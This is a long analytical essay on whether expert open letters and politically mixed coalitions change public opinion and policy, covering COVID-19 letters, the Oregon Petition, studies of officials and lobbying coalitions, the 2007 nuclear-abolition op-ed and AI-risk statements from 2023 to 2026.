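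A paragraph is probably too little to change an opinion formed over decades, which is roughly what Gligorić told Dolan. Implausible wording is an unlikely explanation. In a pilot study, 201 moderates and conservatives had rated both messages above the midpoint of a five-point scale for being believable, clear and suited to a conservative reader.

The result is discouraging for mixed lists but not conclusive. The conservatives in the message vouched for scientists as a class, at no risk to themselves, and few voters today look to Kissinger for guidance. Someone who signs a letter vouches for one claim. Benegal and Scruggs found that Republicans persuaded people when they corrected a false claim about climate science. A conservative signature might therefore make readers more likely to accept a particular claim without increasing their general trust in scientists.

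### Two letters about one pandemic

In October 2020, scientists published two incompatible letters about COVID-19 within days of each other. Three professors, from Harvard, Oxford and Stanford, wrote the Great Barrington Declaration at the offices of the American Institute for Economic Research, a free-market think tank. They wanted governments to protect people at high risk and let everyone else live normally. Their opponents replied in the *Lancet* with the John Snow Memorandum.

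Ioannidis, in *Citation impact and social media visibility of Great Barrington and John Snow*, compared the people behind them.

| | Great Barrington Declaration | John Snow Memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | Herd immunity is coming in any case, so shield those at high risk and avoid lockdowns | Shielding them may be impossible, so control the spread until there are vaccines |
| Original signers | 47 | 34 |
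| Of these, among the most cited scientists | 21 | 15 |
| Of these, with a Twitter account (April 2021) | 19 | 34 |
| Of these, with over 50,000 followers | 3 | 10 |
| Scientists' signatures (April 2021) | 13,796 | 3,600 names listed |
| Scientists' names that readers could check | 443 | 3,600 |

The Declaration also reported 41,895 signatures from medical practitioners and 764,172 from members of the public. Pranksters had signed it too, including one as "Dr Johnny Bananas".

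Ioannidis, a Stanford epidemiologist, concluded that the Declaration was not a fringe view and that its opponents' large Twitter following had made it look like one. The first claim is fair if it means that eminent scientists signed. The proportion of highly cited signers was almost the same on both sides, at 45% and 44%. But organisers choose their original signers, so neither figure shows how many experts held each view. Signers may also be highly cited for work that has nothing to do with epidemics. The Declaration's highly cited signers came from fields that included philosophy, geography and meteorology as well as epidemiology.

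In *John Ioannidis vs the science Kardashian* (2022), the surgeon who blogs as Orac, a harsh critic of the Declaration, objects that Ioannidis relied on an index of scientists' online fame that its inventor meant as a joke. That is a good objection to the index, but it doesn't apply to the plain follower counts. Days before the Declaration appeared, Ioannidis argued in *Scientific petitions and open letters in the covid-19 era* (2020) that the number of signatures should not decide scientific truth.

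The Declaration described its authors as coming "from both the left and right, and around the world", the kind of mix that organisers of such lists look for. It still became associated with one political side. Its authors met Donald Trump's health secretary the day after they signed it, White House officials soon cited it to reporters with approval, and its best-known political supporters in the United States were Republicans. Readers could therefore judge the letter by its host and supporters, regardless of its authors' own politics.

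The Declaration's effect on policy is hard to establish. Respectful Insolence's *Great Barrington Declaration strikes back* (2021), another of Orac's posts, calls it widely influential, but a letter's critics have their own reasons to stress how dangerous it was. Florida's governor had lifted most restrictions on businesses in September, before the Declaration appeared. England began a second lockdown a month after it appeared, but the Memorandum's signers can't take much credit for that because hospitals were filling up. The Declaration probably gave politicians who already opposed lockdowns a respectable source to cite. It may have done more for the people who wrote it, including Jay Bhattacharya, who became director of the US National Institutes of Health in 2025.

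### What visible disagreement does to belief

Anyone who heard about both letters learned that scientists disagreed. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) pooled 43 articles on how people react to uncertainty in science. Learning that experts disagree made people's attitudes slightly less favourable (effect size −0.12) but did not change how credible they found the source. An earlier review of 48 experiments, *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, also traced most of the negative effects to disagreement among experts, and found that admitting the limits of the evidence did less harm. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust across 28 studies,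 23 of which had null results.

The figure of −0.12 happens to be the same size as the average gain in belief from hearing that experts agree. The studies measured different things, so we can't simply subtract one figure from the other. But they suggest that a rival letter could cancel most of a statement's gain if as many people hear about the letter as about the statement.

The Oregon Petition provides a direct test. Arthur Robinson, an American chemist, began circulating it in 1998 to persuade the US government to reject the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty with binding limits on greenhouse gases. It stated that there was no convincing evidence that these gases would cause catastrophic warming. Robinson sent it with an article formatted like a paper in the National Academy of Sciences' journal, and the Academy publicly dissociated itself from the petition. More than 31,000 Americans eventually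 signed.

In 2017 van der Linden and colleagues showed more than 2,000 Americans the 97% figure, a description of the petition, or both. The figure alone raised estimates of scientific agreement by about 20 points, and the petition alone lowered them by about 9. People who saw both ended up roughly where they had started. The petition therefore lowered estimates more when shown with the figure than when shown alone, perhaps because readers who see two conflicting claims go back to their first guess. These estimates of scientific agreement don't show how far the petition changed people's own views of climate change.

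### Real and manufactured dissent

A profession can be almost unanimous and still produce a long rival letter. If 97% of 100,000 scientists agree on something, 3,000 do not, which is nearly as many names as the John Snow Memorandum listed. Like any list of chosen signers, such a letter is weak evidence of what the profession thinks. The Oregon Petition was open to anyone with a bachelor's degree in a science or a related field. More than ten million Americans qualified, and about 0.3% of them signed. The organisers counted 39 climatologists among the signers.

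Manufactured dissent comes from people who want the public to believe that a settled question is open. The tobacco industry did this with the health effects of smoking, and a Brown & Williamson executive wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product". According to the National Academy of Sciences' *The Science of Science Communication III* (2018), journalists have since become better at avoiding false balance, which is giving a few dissenters as much space as the majority.

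The Oregon Petition resembles the tobacco case because it imitated the look of an official journal and counted signers with no relevant training. The Great Barrington Declaration is harder to classify. A think tank opposed to lockdowns hosted it, and a large share of its signatures could not be checked, but the researchers who wrote it worked on infectious disease and health policy and had argued for similar views before. The dispute was partly about facts, such as whether a country could shield its old people while the virus spread among the young, and partly about values, such as how many weeks of school a government should give up to prevent a death. Experts can honestly disagree about values even when they agree on every fact.

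Most readers would struggle to make these distinctions. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave 320 people, in three samples, 16 short news articles each. Each article reported a real scientific finding on a neutral subject and quoted a second person who called it debatable. That person was either a specialist or a professor from another field, such as a microbiologist commenting on evolutionary ecology. Some also had a vested interest, such as a job with a maker of weight-loss pills.

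| Sample | Belief in the finding after a specialist disagreed (0 to 10) | After a professor from another field disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 5.54 | 6.19 |
| International online sample | 5.94 | 6.24 |
| Australian online sample | 6.37 | 6.83 |

People discounted critics from the wrong field slightly. Vested interests made even less difference. Only the students believed the finding more when its critic stood to gain from attacking it (an average of 6.06 versus 5.67). The Australians trusted such critics less (3.96 versus 4.95), but that did not increase their belief in the finding. The study had no version without a critic, so it can't show how much a critic lowers belief.

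These readers saw one critic, with the job title printed beside the name. A letter with 31,000 signatures rarely gives each signer's job title, and readers are unlikely to check the names one by one. In two experiments with national samples of Americans, Braman's *Assessing the Credibility of Constitutional Experts* found that people were more likely to call constitutional experts credible when the experts' opinion suited their own policy views. When two rival letters are in the news, people on each side can therefore find experts they consider credible.

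Warning people in advance helps. In the 2017 experiment, participants who first read that politically motivated groups try to make scientists look divided kept about a third of the gain from the 97% figure after seeing the petition. Those who also read that some of the petition's signatures were fake, and that fewer than 1% of its signers had a background in climate science, kept about two thirds. An organiser who expects a rival letter could therefore publish such facts first, but only if they are true of the rivals. A warning about fake experts would mislead readers if it were used against a letter like the Declaration, whose authors did work in the field.

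## Do officials respond to experts and mixed coalitions?

Officials change their positions when someone tells them what experts have found. In the best-known experiment, they moved by about a quarter to half a point on a seven-point scale, and in Brazil similar information changed what town governments did. It is much less clear whether a politically mixed group of backers moves them further. Lobbying coalitions that unite different kinds of interests tend to get more of what they want, but the evidence on coalitions that unite the two parties is thin and conflicting. Successful coalitions of either kind may also have backed policies that were going to succeed anyway.

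### One sentence from the experts

Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, surveyed 690 local and state policymakers in the United States, 47% of them Democrats and 48% Republicans. They answered questions about needle exchanges (which give drug users clean needles to prevent disease), bans on genetically modified food, and rent control. Lee chose issues where expert findings suit different parties. Most Democrats welcome research showing that needle exchanges don't increase drug use, while most Republicans welcome research showing that rent control doesn't make more affordable housing available.

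On each issue, some randomly chosen respondents read a sentence saying that experts from several universities had examined the question and reached that conclusion. All respondents then guessed what share of the relevant experts agreed with it and said how strongly they supported or opposed the policy.

The sentence raised officials' estimates of expert agreement by the equivalent of 6 to 11 percentage points. It also moved their own positions towards the experts' by about half a point on a seven-point scale for rent control and genetically modified food. The shift on needle exchanges was about a quarter of a point, which could be due to chance. The published margins of error imply effect sizes of roughly 0.25 for the first two topics and 0.12 for needle exchanges. Most consensus messages have moved the public's policy views by less than 0.1, so officials seem at least as open to expert opinion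 as voters are, though the topics differ too much for a close comparison.

Lee then showed the sentence to the people who had not yet seen it and asked them again. Officials who had initially disagreed with the experts moved by about 0.3 to 0.7 points, at least as far as most of those who had started out neutral. This suggests that politicians don't hold their views more firmly when contradicted, but the evidence is weaker than the randomised comparison. No group answered twice without seeing the sentence in between, and people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time anyway. The second question also began "In light of this information", which made the researcher's interest fairly obvious.

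### Where party still mattered

Lee found no statistically significant difference between the parties in how far officials moved on the seven-point scale. The result is different when the answers are reduced to whether an official sided with the experts at all. The percentages below come from the estimates in Lee's appendix.

| Position in line with the experts | Democrats, not told | Democrats, told | Republicans, not told | Republicans, told |
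|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports needle exchanges | 82% | 86% | 47% | 45% |
| Opposes a ban on genetically modified food | 34% | 44% | 44% | 55% |
| Opposes rent control | 13% | 18% | 49% | 70% |

Each group had only a little over 100 people, so most of these changes could be noise. The 21-point rise in opposition to rent control among Republicans is too large to be noise, and it is reliably bigger than the 5-point rise among Democrats. Among officials who did not already oppose rent control, the sentence led about 41% of Republicans and 6% of Democrats to oppose it. Democrats became less supportive of the policy, but few came to oppose it.

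The seven-point scale may understate this difference. The share of Republicans who strongly opposed rent control rose from 23% to 40%, and those who already strongly opposed it could not move further on the scale. Lee accepts that the results can't rule out partisan motives and that the simpler measure gives stronger evidence for them. Officials of both parties cared about being right, but they were more easily convinced of what they wanted to hear. On rent control, the same true sentence widened the gap between the parties from 36 points to 52.

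Hicks, Bondi and colleagues, in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, reran Lee's analysis with the published code and found it almost perfectly replicable. That confirms the calculations but doesn't show that a new sample would produce the same results. Lee's respondents came from more urban, more educated and less pro-Trump places than is typical, though the repeated-question results hardly changed when Lee weighted the sample to correct for this.

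The experts in Lee's sentence had no stated politics, so the result doesn't show whether a politically mixed list would help. The officials a mixed list might help persuade are those who find the conclusion unwelcome, such as Republicans reading about needle exchanges, but nobody seems to have shown officials the same finding with and without a conservative's name on it.

### Officials follow the research someone gives them

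Daniel Bergan and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 232 elected local officials and describe it in Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* The four policies were cash assistance, rent control, stand-your-ground laws (which let people use force in self-defence without first trying to retreat) and focused deterrence (policing aimed at the people most likely to commit violence). Each official read real evidence on two of them. Some of it was strong, from several large studies, and some was weak, such as a local news story about one small programme in Birmingham, Alabama.

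In Bergan's experiment, strong evidence raised officials' support by about one point on a seven-point scale, and weak evidence barely changed it. This means officials can tell good research from an anecdote. Short letters, which offer names instead of studies, may therefore persuade them less. In Lee's experiment, a sentence announcing experts' conclusions moved officials about half as far as Bergan's summary of strong studies did, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to attribute the whole difference to the evidence.

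Officials in Bergan's study read strong research in favour of rent control and became more supportive by over a point, while those in Lee's study read that economists had found it did not increase affordable housing and became more opposed. Both groups read something true, since rent control can help the tenants who have it without adding homes. So any organiser who reaches officials first with a respectable finding can move them, and a rival group with a different finding can probably move them back.

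### When information changed what governments did

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) tested whether research changes what officials do as well as what they believe, in experiments covering 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one experiment, officials who learned the results of studies of early childhood programmes adjusted their beliefs, and gave more weight to studies with large samples. In another, the researchers told randomly chosen mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. These mayors' towns became 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

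Adam Zelizer briefed legislators in an American state on pending bills. The host of the Niskanen Center podcast *When policymakers follow informed expertise* introduces this work as evidence that lawmakers will listen to expert information and share it with colleagues. A letter to a legislature could therefore affect members who never read it.

These studies are the best evidence for premise 5, because the researchers assigned the information at random and, in Brazil, observed policy. But a tax reminder is close to an ideal case for persuading officials, much as a free vaccine was for persuading the public, because it is cheap, brings in money and offends no party. Local officials deciding a question that gets little public attention also have more freedom than a president who has campaigned on a tariff. Hoover and Trump had already made promises when economists wrote to them in 1930 and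 2018.

### Coalitions of unlike interests

No large dataset covers expert letters and what governments did next. The closest substitute is research on lobbying coalitions, which are groups that campaign together for the same policy. Political scientists have recorded who joined hundreds of these coalitions and whether they won. The comparison with experts is loose, because the members are businesses, unions, charities and campaigning organisations.

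In *When Diversity Works* (2019), Junk studied 122 coalitions on 50 political issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. A coalition counted as more diverse if it united different types of interest, such as a business association and an environmental charity. More diverse coalitions got what they wanted more often than coalitions of similar groups on issues that many other lobbyists were also working on, but less often on obscure issues.

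Junk gives two reasons to expect this. When many organisations are watching, politicians worry about adopting something that lacks broad support, and an alliance of usual opponents reassures them. Competition also gives the members of such an alliance a reason to settle their differences. On an obscure issue, the members still have to make concessions to each other, but politicians have little need for reassurance. The study averages between two and three coalitions per issue, so it provides little evidence about any single issue, and it does not show where the line between salient and obscure falls.

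Most expert statements are meant for newspapers and address issues that are already prominent or that the signers want to make prominent. Junk's results suggest that a broad list of signers helps more in these cases than in a technical consultation, where a few specialists who agree on the details may do better.

Geoff Lorenz studied an earlier stage of lawmaking, as he explains in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*. Most bills in the US Congress die in committee because the chair never takes them up. Lorenz used records of which groups had publicly supported or opposed more than 4,700 bills introduced from 2005 to 2014. Committees were markedly more likely to act on bills whose supporters came from many different industries and causes. Large coalitions tended to do worse than small ones when other things were equal, and supporters' campaign donations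 made no detectable difference.

In Lorenz's account, committee time is scarce and chairs don't want to spend it on a bill that will fail later. Varied supporters have connections to many members' districts, so a chair can infer from their support that the bill can probably win votes elsewhere. This fits the finding that diverse coalitions mattered more when control of the government was split between parties and bills were harder to pass.

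If expert letters work in the same way, a varied list of signers is more useful than a long one, because twenty signers from medicine, farming, the army and the churches tell a chair about more groups of voters than a thousand economists do.

### Many interests or both parties?

A coalition can represent many kinds of interest without being politically mixed. Lorenz compares two bills that Republicans promoted in 2017. The bill to repeal Obama's health law failed, and the organisations opposing it were far more varied than those supporting it. That year's tax cut became law. It had fewer supporters than opponents, but its supporters represented more kinds of interest. No Democrat voted for it, so its varied support had not brought the parties together.

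Maraam Dwidar measured both kinds of diversity in coalitions that commented on the rules US federal agencies write to put laws into effect. An agency publishes a draft rule, anyone can send comments, and the agency must respond to them before it issues the final version. Dwidar collected comments signed jointly by several organisations on nearly 350 rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. She used plagiarism-detection software to find phrases that appeared in both the comment and the final rule, and credited a coalition with more influence when more of the wording matched.

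Comments quote the draft rule, so some of the matching phrases could be the agency's own. Dwidar removed the quotations by hand from one year's comments, about 225 of them, and the new scores had a correlation of about 0.92 with the old ones. A harder problem to fix is that an agency can adopt a coalition's wording on a detail while rejecting what the coalition mainly wanted.

In the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019), Dwidar found that organisationally diverse coalitions, such as Sony working with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), had much more influence, but that bipartisan ones, such as the ACLU working with the National Rifle Association, had no such advantage.

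Dodyk (2024), in *Information collusion in lobbying coalitions*, says that Dwidar found both organisational and partisan diversity to predict influence, but this appears to be a mistake. The abstract of Dwidar's article, reproduced in her profile in the political scientists' directory Women Also Know Stuff (*Maraam Dwidar, Ph.D*), says that agencies favour organisationally diverse coalitions "and not coalitions that are bipartisan". Her university's summary, the Maxwell School's *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2021), gives the same finding, as does her interview. Dodyk also cites a second article by Dwidar, on groups that represent disadvantaged people, but its abstract credits organisational diversity and money and does not mention party.

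Bipartisan coalitions may still have a moderate benefit that Dwidar's data could easily miss, because few of the coalitions had members from both sides. Dwidar sorted groups into Democratic-leaning, Republican-leaning and nonpartisan, and most coalitions were either wholly nonpartisan or nonpartisan groups working with one party's allies.

Jesse Crosson reports the opposite result for Congress, from a book in progress with Lorenz and Alexander Furnas. In an interview with Grossmann (2025), *Counterproductive interest group polarization*, Crosson says that coalitions of Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning groups are as effective as ever, and may be more so because such alliances are now surprising. They have also become harder to build. Since the 1990s, groups have increasingly taken their party's side on subjects outside their own field, and party leaders may punish a group that helps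 the other side.

The two findings are compatible if agencies and legislatures need different things. A committee chair needs votes, and a bipartisan alliance suggests where to find them. An agency doesn't need votes, but it may have to defend its rule in court, so comments are useful to it mainly for the information they contain. Agencies might therefore benefit from hearing from a technology company and a civil liberties group together, regardless of which party each prefers.

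Crosson has heard that groups sometimes keep their cross-party work secret, and gives the example of the NRA and Defenders of Wildlife working together to preserve land in the West. A private alliance can reassure the legislators who know about it without angering either group's members. Members can see an open letter, which is one reason some of the people whose signatures would be most useful refuse to sign.

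### Winning is not the same as influencing

All of these lobbying studies compare existing coalitions with one another, and none assigned coalitions to bills at random. Groups have limited time and prefer to spend it on promising proposals, so a popular, well-drafted bill that is likely to pass will attract support from all kinds of organisations.

An invented example shows how far this can mislead. Suppose a legislature considers 200 strong bills, each with a 50% chance of passing, and 800 weak bills, each with a 5% chance. Diverse coalitions form around half of the strong bills and a tenth of the weak ones, but don't affect whether any bill passes.

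| | Bills | Expected to pass | Share passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a diverse coalition | 180 | 54 | 30% |
| Without one | 820 | 86 | about 10% |

Bills with diverse backing pass about three times as often as other bills, but this could be true even if the backing had no effect. Researchers can adjust for features of a bill that they can measure, such as its sponsor's party, but insiders' sense that a bill is going to pass is much harder to measure. Lorenz's explanation faces the same problem, because it holds that chairs value a diverse coalition as a sign that a bill is viable. On that explanation, the coalition helps the bill onto the agenda only if the chair would not otherwise have known it was viable.

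The bias can also make a useful tactic look useless, if groups seek unlikely allies only when they are losing. Devin Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence* has this problem in studying public pressure campaigns, which collect thousands of letters about a proposed rule. Judge-Lord coded whether each coalition got the outcome it sought on a random sample of rules, and found little evidence that such campaigns directly increase success. He notes that groups' decisions to launch a campaign probably depend on how they expect the rule to turn out. Coalitions did win more often when they got more members of Congress involved, but legislators sided mostly with business-led coalitions, while public interest groups ran most of the campaigns.

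### What a joint proposal can hide

Dodyk's model shows how opponents who agree on a proposal might have agreed to keep quiet. Researchers usually assume that such opponents have pooled what they know. In the model, two groups with different aims each want a policymaker to replace an existing policy. Each can pay for a study of its proposal and then show or hide the result, but can't fake it.

The paper illustrates the model with a proposal that has a 25% chance of being good before anyone studies it. A favourable study raises that to 60% and an unfavourable one lowers it to 10%. Those figures imply that two favourable studies would raise it to 87%, and one of each to 33%.

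Suppose the existing policy has a 50% chance of being good. If the groups lobby separately, each studies its own proposal and shows the result if it is favourable. Any proposal the policymaker accepts then has a 60% chance of being good. If the groups back one proposal together, they can commission two studies and show only the more favourable one. The policymaker sees a single favourable study and can't tell whether a second exists. The proposal then has only a 51% chance of being good, barely better than the existing policy, and if the groups hid an unfavourable result, the chance is only 33%.

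If the existing policy has a 70% chance of being good, the groups need two favourable studies to persuade the policymaker. In that case, joining forces gives the policymaker more information than lobbying separately would. Dodyk finds that hiding is most likely when the groups' aims differ moderately and the existing policy is weak.

Dodyk's model is theoretical and comes with no data on how often real coalitions hide results. If scientists who sign a letter hide an unfavourable study, others in their field can still publish it. But a joint letter includes no rebuttal, and the model suggests that opponents who sign together may also hide unfavourable evidence.

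### How to judge whether a statement caused a policy

A statement caused a policy if, without the statement, the policy would have been different, later, or never adopted. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the statement, so researchers have to look for facts that would be likely if it mattered and unlikely if it did not.

Politicians' praise for a statement is weak evidence that it influenced them, because they like to cite distinguished support for things they already intend to do. If a leader would quote the statement 90% of the time when it had changed the leader's mind and 70% of the time when it had not, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.3. A public reversal soon after the statement is much stronger evidence. If that would happen 30% of the time when a statement mattered and 3% of the time when it did not, the ratio is 10. All of these percentages are invented for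 illustration. Other useful checks are whether the government had already begun the policy, whether it adopted demands that nobody else was making, and whether similar statements at other times got the same response.

### "A World Free of Nuclear Weapons"

On 4 January 2007 the *Wall Street Journal* published "A World Free of Nuclear Weapons", an article by two Republicans and two Democrats. George Shultz had been secretary of state under Ronald Reagan, and Henry Kissinger under Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford. William Perry had been Bill Clinton's defence secretary, and Sam Nunn had chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee. They called on the United States to lead an effort to abolish nuclear weapons, through steps including deeper cuts to arsenals, longer warning times before a launch, ratifying the treaty that bans nuclear tests, and ending the production of material for bombs.

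The list was small and balanced, and at least one signer, Kissinger, was surprising. He had made his name in 1957 with a book arguing that limited nuclear war could be a usable option. Shultz's signature was less surprising because he had been with Reagan at the 1986 Reykjavik summit, where Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed abolishing nuclear weapons. The article grew out of a conference that Shultz and the physicist Sidney Drell held for the summit's twentieth anniversary.

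In June 2007 Margaret Beckett, the British foreign secretary, endorsed the goal in a speech in Washington. Barack Obama adopted it during his campaign that October. A year after the first article, the four men published another, supported by more than a dozen former secretaries of state, defence secretaries and national security advisers from both parties. Obama's Republican opponent, John McCain, spoke in favour of the goal in May 2008. In Prague in April 2009, Obama committed the United States to seeking a world without nuclear weapons, though he said it might not be achieved in his lifetime. He received all four men at the White House the next month. In 2010 he signed New START, a treaty with Russia that limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads.

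The results look different when each is compared with what would probably have happened anyway. Without that comparison, this seems to be the most successful mixed statement of recent decades.

| Result | What was already under way | Likely effect of the article |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders of both parties spoke in favour of abolition | Neither presidential candidate had campaigned on it in 2004 | Probably large |
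| Obama's Prague speech | Obama had written about the nuclear freeze movement as a student and worked on securing weapons as a senator | Made it safer to give, and perhaps bolder |
| New START | The previous treaty was due to expire in December 2009, and George W. Bush had agreed with Russia in 2008 to work on a replacement | Small for the treaty itself, possibly larger for the Senate vote |
| Fewer American warheads | The stockpile had been falling since the 1960s, and Bush ordered it almost halved in 2004 | Little sign of any |
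| Test ban treaty | The Senate had rejected it in 1999 | None so far: the Senate has not voted on it again |

The strongest evidence against an effect is the number of warheads. The American stockpile fell by about half under George W. Bush, who never adopted the goal of abolition, from about 10,500 warheads in 2001 to 5,100 in 2009. Under Obama, who did adopt it, the stockpile fell by about another quarter, to about 3,800 by 2017. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Obama, because large stockpiles are easier to cut than small ones and relations with Russia worsened after 2012. Even so, the warhead numbers alone give no sign that something important happened in 2007.

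Obama's government also planned to replace most of the country's nuclear missiles, submarines and bombers over about thirty years. To win Republican votes for New START, it promised about $85 billion over a decade for the laboratories and factories that maintain the warheads. The four authors had called for more money for the laboratories in a 2010 article. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor.

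The 2007 article's clearest effect was on what respectable politicians could say. In December 1996, about sixty retired generals and admirals from many countries had also called for movement towards abolition, including Lee Butler, who had commanded America's strategic nuclear forces. They were at least as well qualified on nuclear war as the 2007 signatories, and many had even more reason to be reluctant to call for abolition. But the Clinton administration did not take up the goal, and no presidential candidate of either main party made it a theme in 2000.

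Political balance is one possible reason for the difference, because the generals had no party and so could not offer political protection to either side. But the four authors were also better known in Washington, they wrote just before an open presidential election, and after 2001 many Americans worried more about terrorists with a bomb than about Russia. They also published four more joint articles by 2013 and had the help of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that Nunn led. One comparison can't separate these explanations. Including Democrats among the authors also didn't prevent opposition from people who had served Democratic presidents. In November 2007 Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, and John Deutch, who had run the CIA under Clinton, attacked the goal of abolition in the same newspaper.

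The vote on New START is the one point where a few Republicans clearly decided the outcome. A treaty needs the support of two thirds of the senators voting, which on 22 December 2010 meant 65 of 97. The 58 Democrats and their allies all voted yes, so the treaty needed at least seven Republicans, and it got 13. Three weeks earlier, Kissinger and Shultz had made the Republican case for ratification in the *Washington Post* with three other former secretaries of state, James Baker, Lawrence Eagleburger and Colin Powell. Kissinger and Shultz had co-written a famous mixed statement, but to win Republican votes for the treaty they joined a list made up entirely of Republicans, all of whom had served Republican presidents. Nobody can say how many votes the article changed, since the military's leaders also backed the treaty and the money for the laboratories also had appeal.

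## Statements on AI risk, 2023 to 2026

Between March 2023 and November 2026, campaigners published six prominent statements on the risks of AI. Their signers became more varied over time, but no government has imposed the pause, the prohibition or the global slowdown that three of the statements demanded. Governments did act on AI in those years, but often on plans that predated the relevant statement.

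### A six-month pause, then a single sentence

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all key developers, and that governments should impose one if companies did not agree quickly. It also called for new regulators, outside audits, watermarks on AI-made content and liability for harm caused by AI.

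The first 1,100 or so signers included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture (Fortune, 2023). Leading AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also signed, and the total eventually reached 31,810. The best-known signers were researchers and technology executives, and the organisers made no visible effort to balance left and right.

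The letter's first note cites a paper on the dangers of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors, who were among the letter's sharpest critics. They objected that it dwelt on imagined future minds and neglected present harms, such as the exploitation of workers. The letter did mention propaganda and lost jobs. But the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the pause would not have covered systems already on the market, so it would have done little about the harms Bender and Gebru had in mind.

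Others thought the request impractical. Bill Gates said that asking one group to pause would not solve the problem, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. No major laboratory announced a pause in response. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he didn't present this as a concession. Musk incorporated his own AI company, xAI, in the month he signed the letter.

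Two months later, Gates and Altman signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single sentence says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it when it appeared on 30 May 2023 (Roose 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). The statement committed signatories to no policy, which is probably why people who had rejected the pause could accept it.

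This statement was the closest of the six to a pure expert list. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* lists signatories who wrote the standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning, as well as the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The signatories were mixed mainly in that they came from rival companies and different countries, with professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing signing alongside Americans. The leading names on the organiser's page include a Democratic congressman, Ted Lieu, but no Republican politician.

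Critics suspected the company heads of signing to advertise how powerful their products were, or to invite rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow. These possible motives make an executive's signature harder to interpret, though few companies want to tell customers that their industry might cause human extinction. The suspicion applies less to academics such as Bengio.

The extinction statement may have made AI risk a more respectable subject, but the American and British governments were already working on it. Six days before the statement appeared, Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, discussed existential threats with the heads of the same three companies, and Altman had already asked the US Senate for a licensing system. In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. In October President Biden ordered developers of the largest models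 to report their safety tests to the government, and at a British summit in November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in 2025.

### Left and right against superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence, which Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported on 22 October 2025, went much further. Its signers want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely, and "strong public buy-in". It had more than 50,000 signatures within weeks and 134,015 by August 2026.

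The list included Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck from the political right and Susan Rice from the left. AI researchers signed alongside celebrities, including Prince Harry, Meghan and the actor Stephen Fry, and clergy, including Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. Hardin also names Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who was the top military officer under George W. Bush and Obama. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had signed the sentence about extinction, did not sign this statement.

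Johnnie Moore was among the more surprising signatories. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* describes him as an evangelical leader who was one of Trump's earliest supporters and advisers, and Trump's officials were dismissing concerns about superintelligence. (The Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, donates to Transformer's publisher.) But a religious conservative may have other reasons to dislike machines meant to replace people, so Moore may have been less reluctant to sign than his ties to Trump suggest.

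Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that the signers did not specify how a moratorium would work and that one would be hard to carry out. The blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Both points are reasonable, but the missing details matter because the signers did not all describe the text the same way. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, announced that "experts want to ban it". Russell, who also signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The statement also leaves open how large a consensus counts as broad and who would measure it.

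The federal government moved in the opposite direction. A week before the statement appeared, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused an Anthropic executive of "fear-mongering". In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws on AI. New York's governor signed a law on frontier AI that month, but the legislature had passed it in June, before the statement. California's governor had signed a similar law three weeks before the statement.

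Left and right had also been allied on AI regulation before the statement. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, after Bannon and others on the right had campaigned against the ban alongside Democrats. The statement made this alliance more visible, which could still have been useful to a politician who hadn't noticed it.

### Principles from organisations, a pledge from YouTube

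The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 came mainly from organisations. They wrote it in a series of workshops and ratified it in New Orleans, according to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026). Its 33 principles include a ban on legal personhood for AI, labels that tell people when they are dealing with a bot, and criminal liability for executives whose systems cause certain egregious harms.

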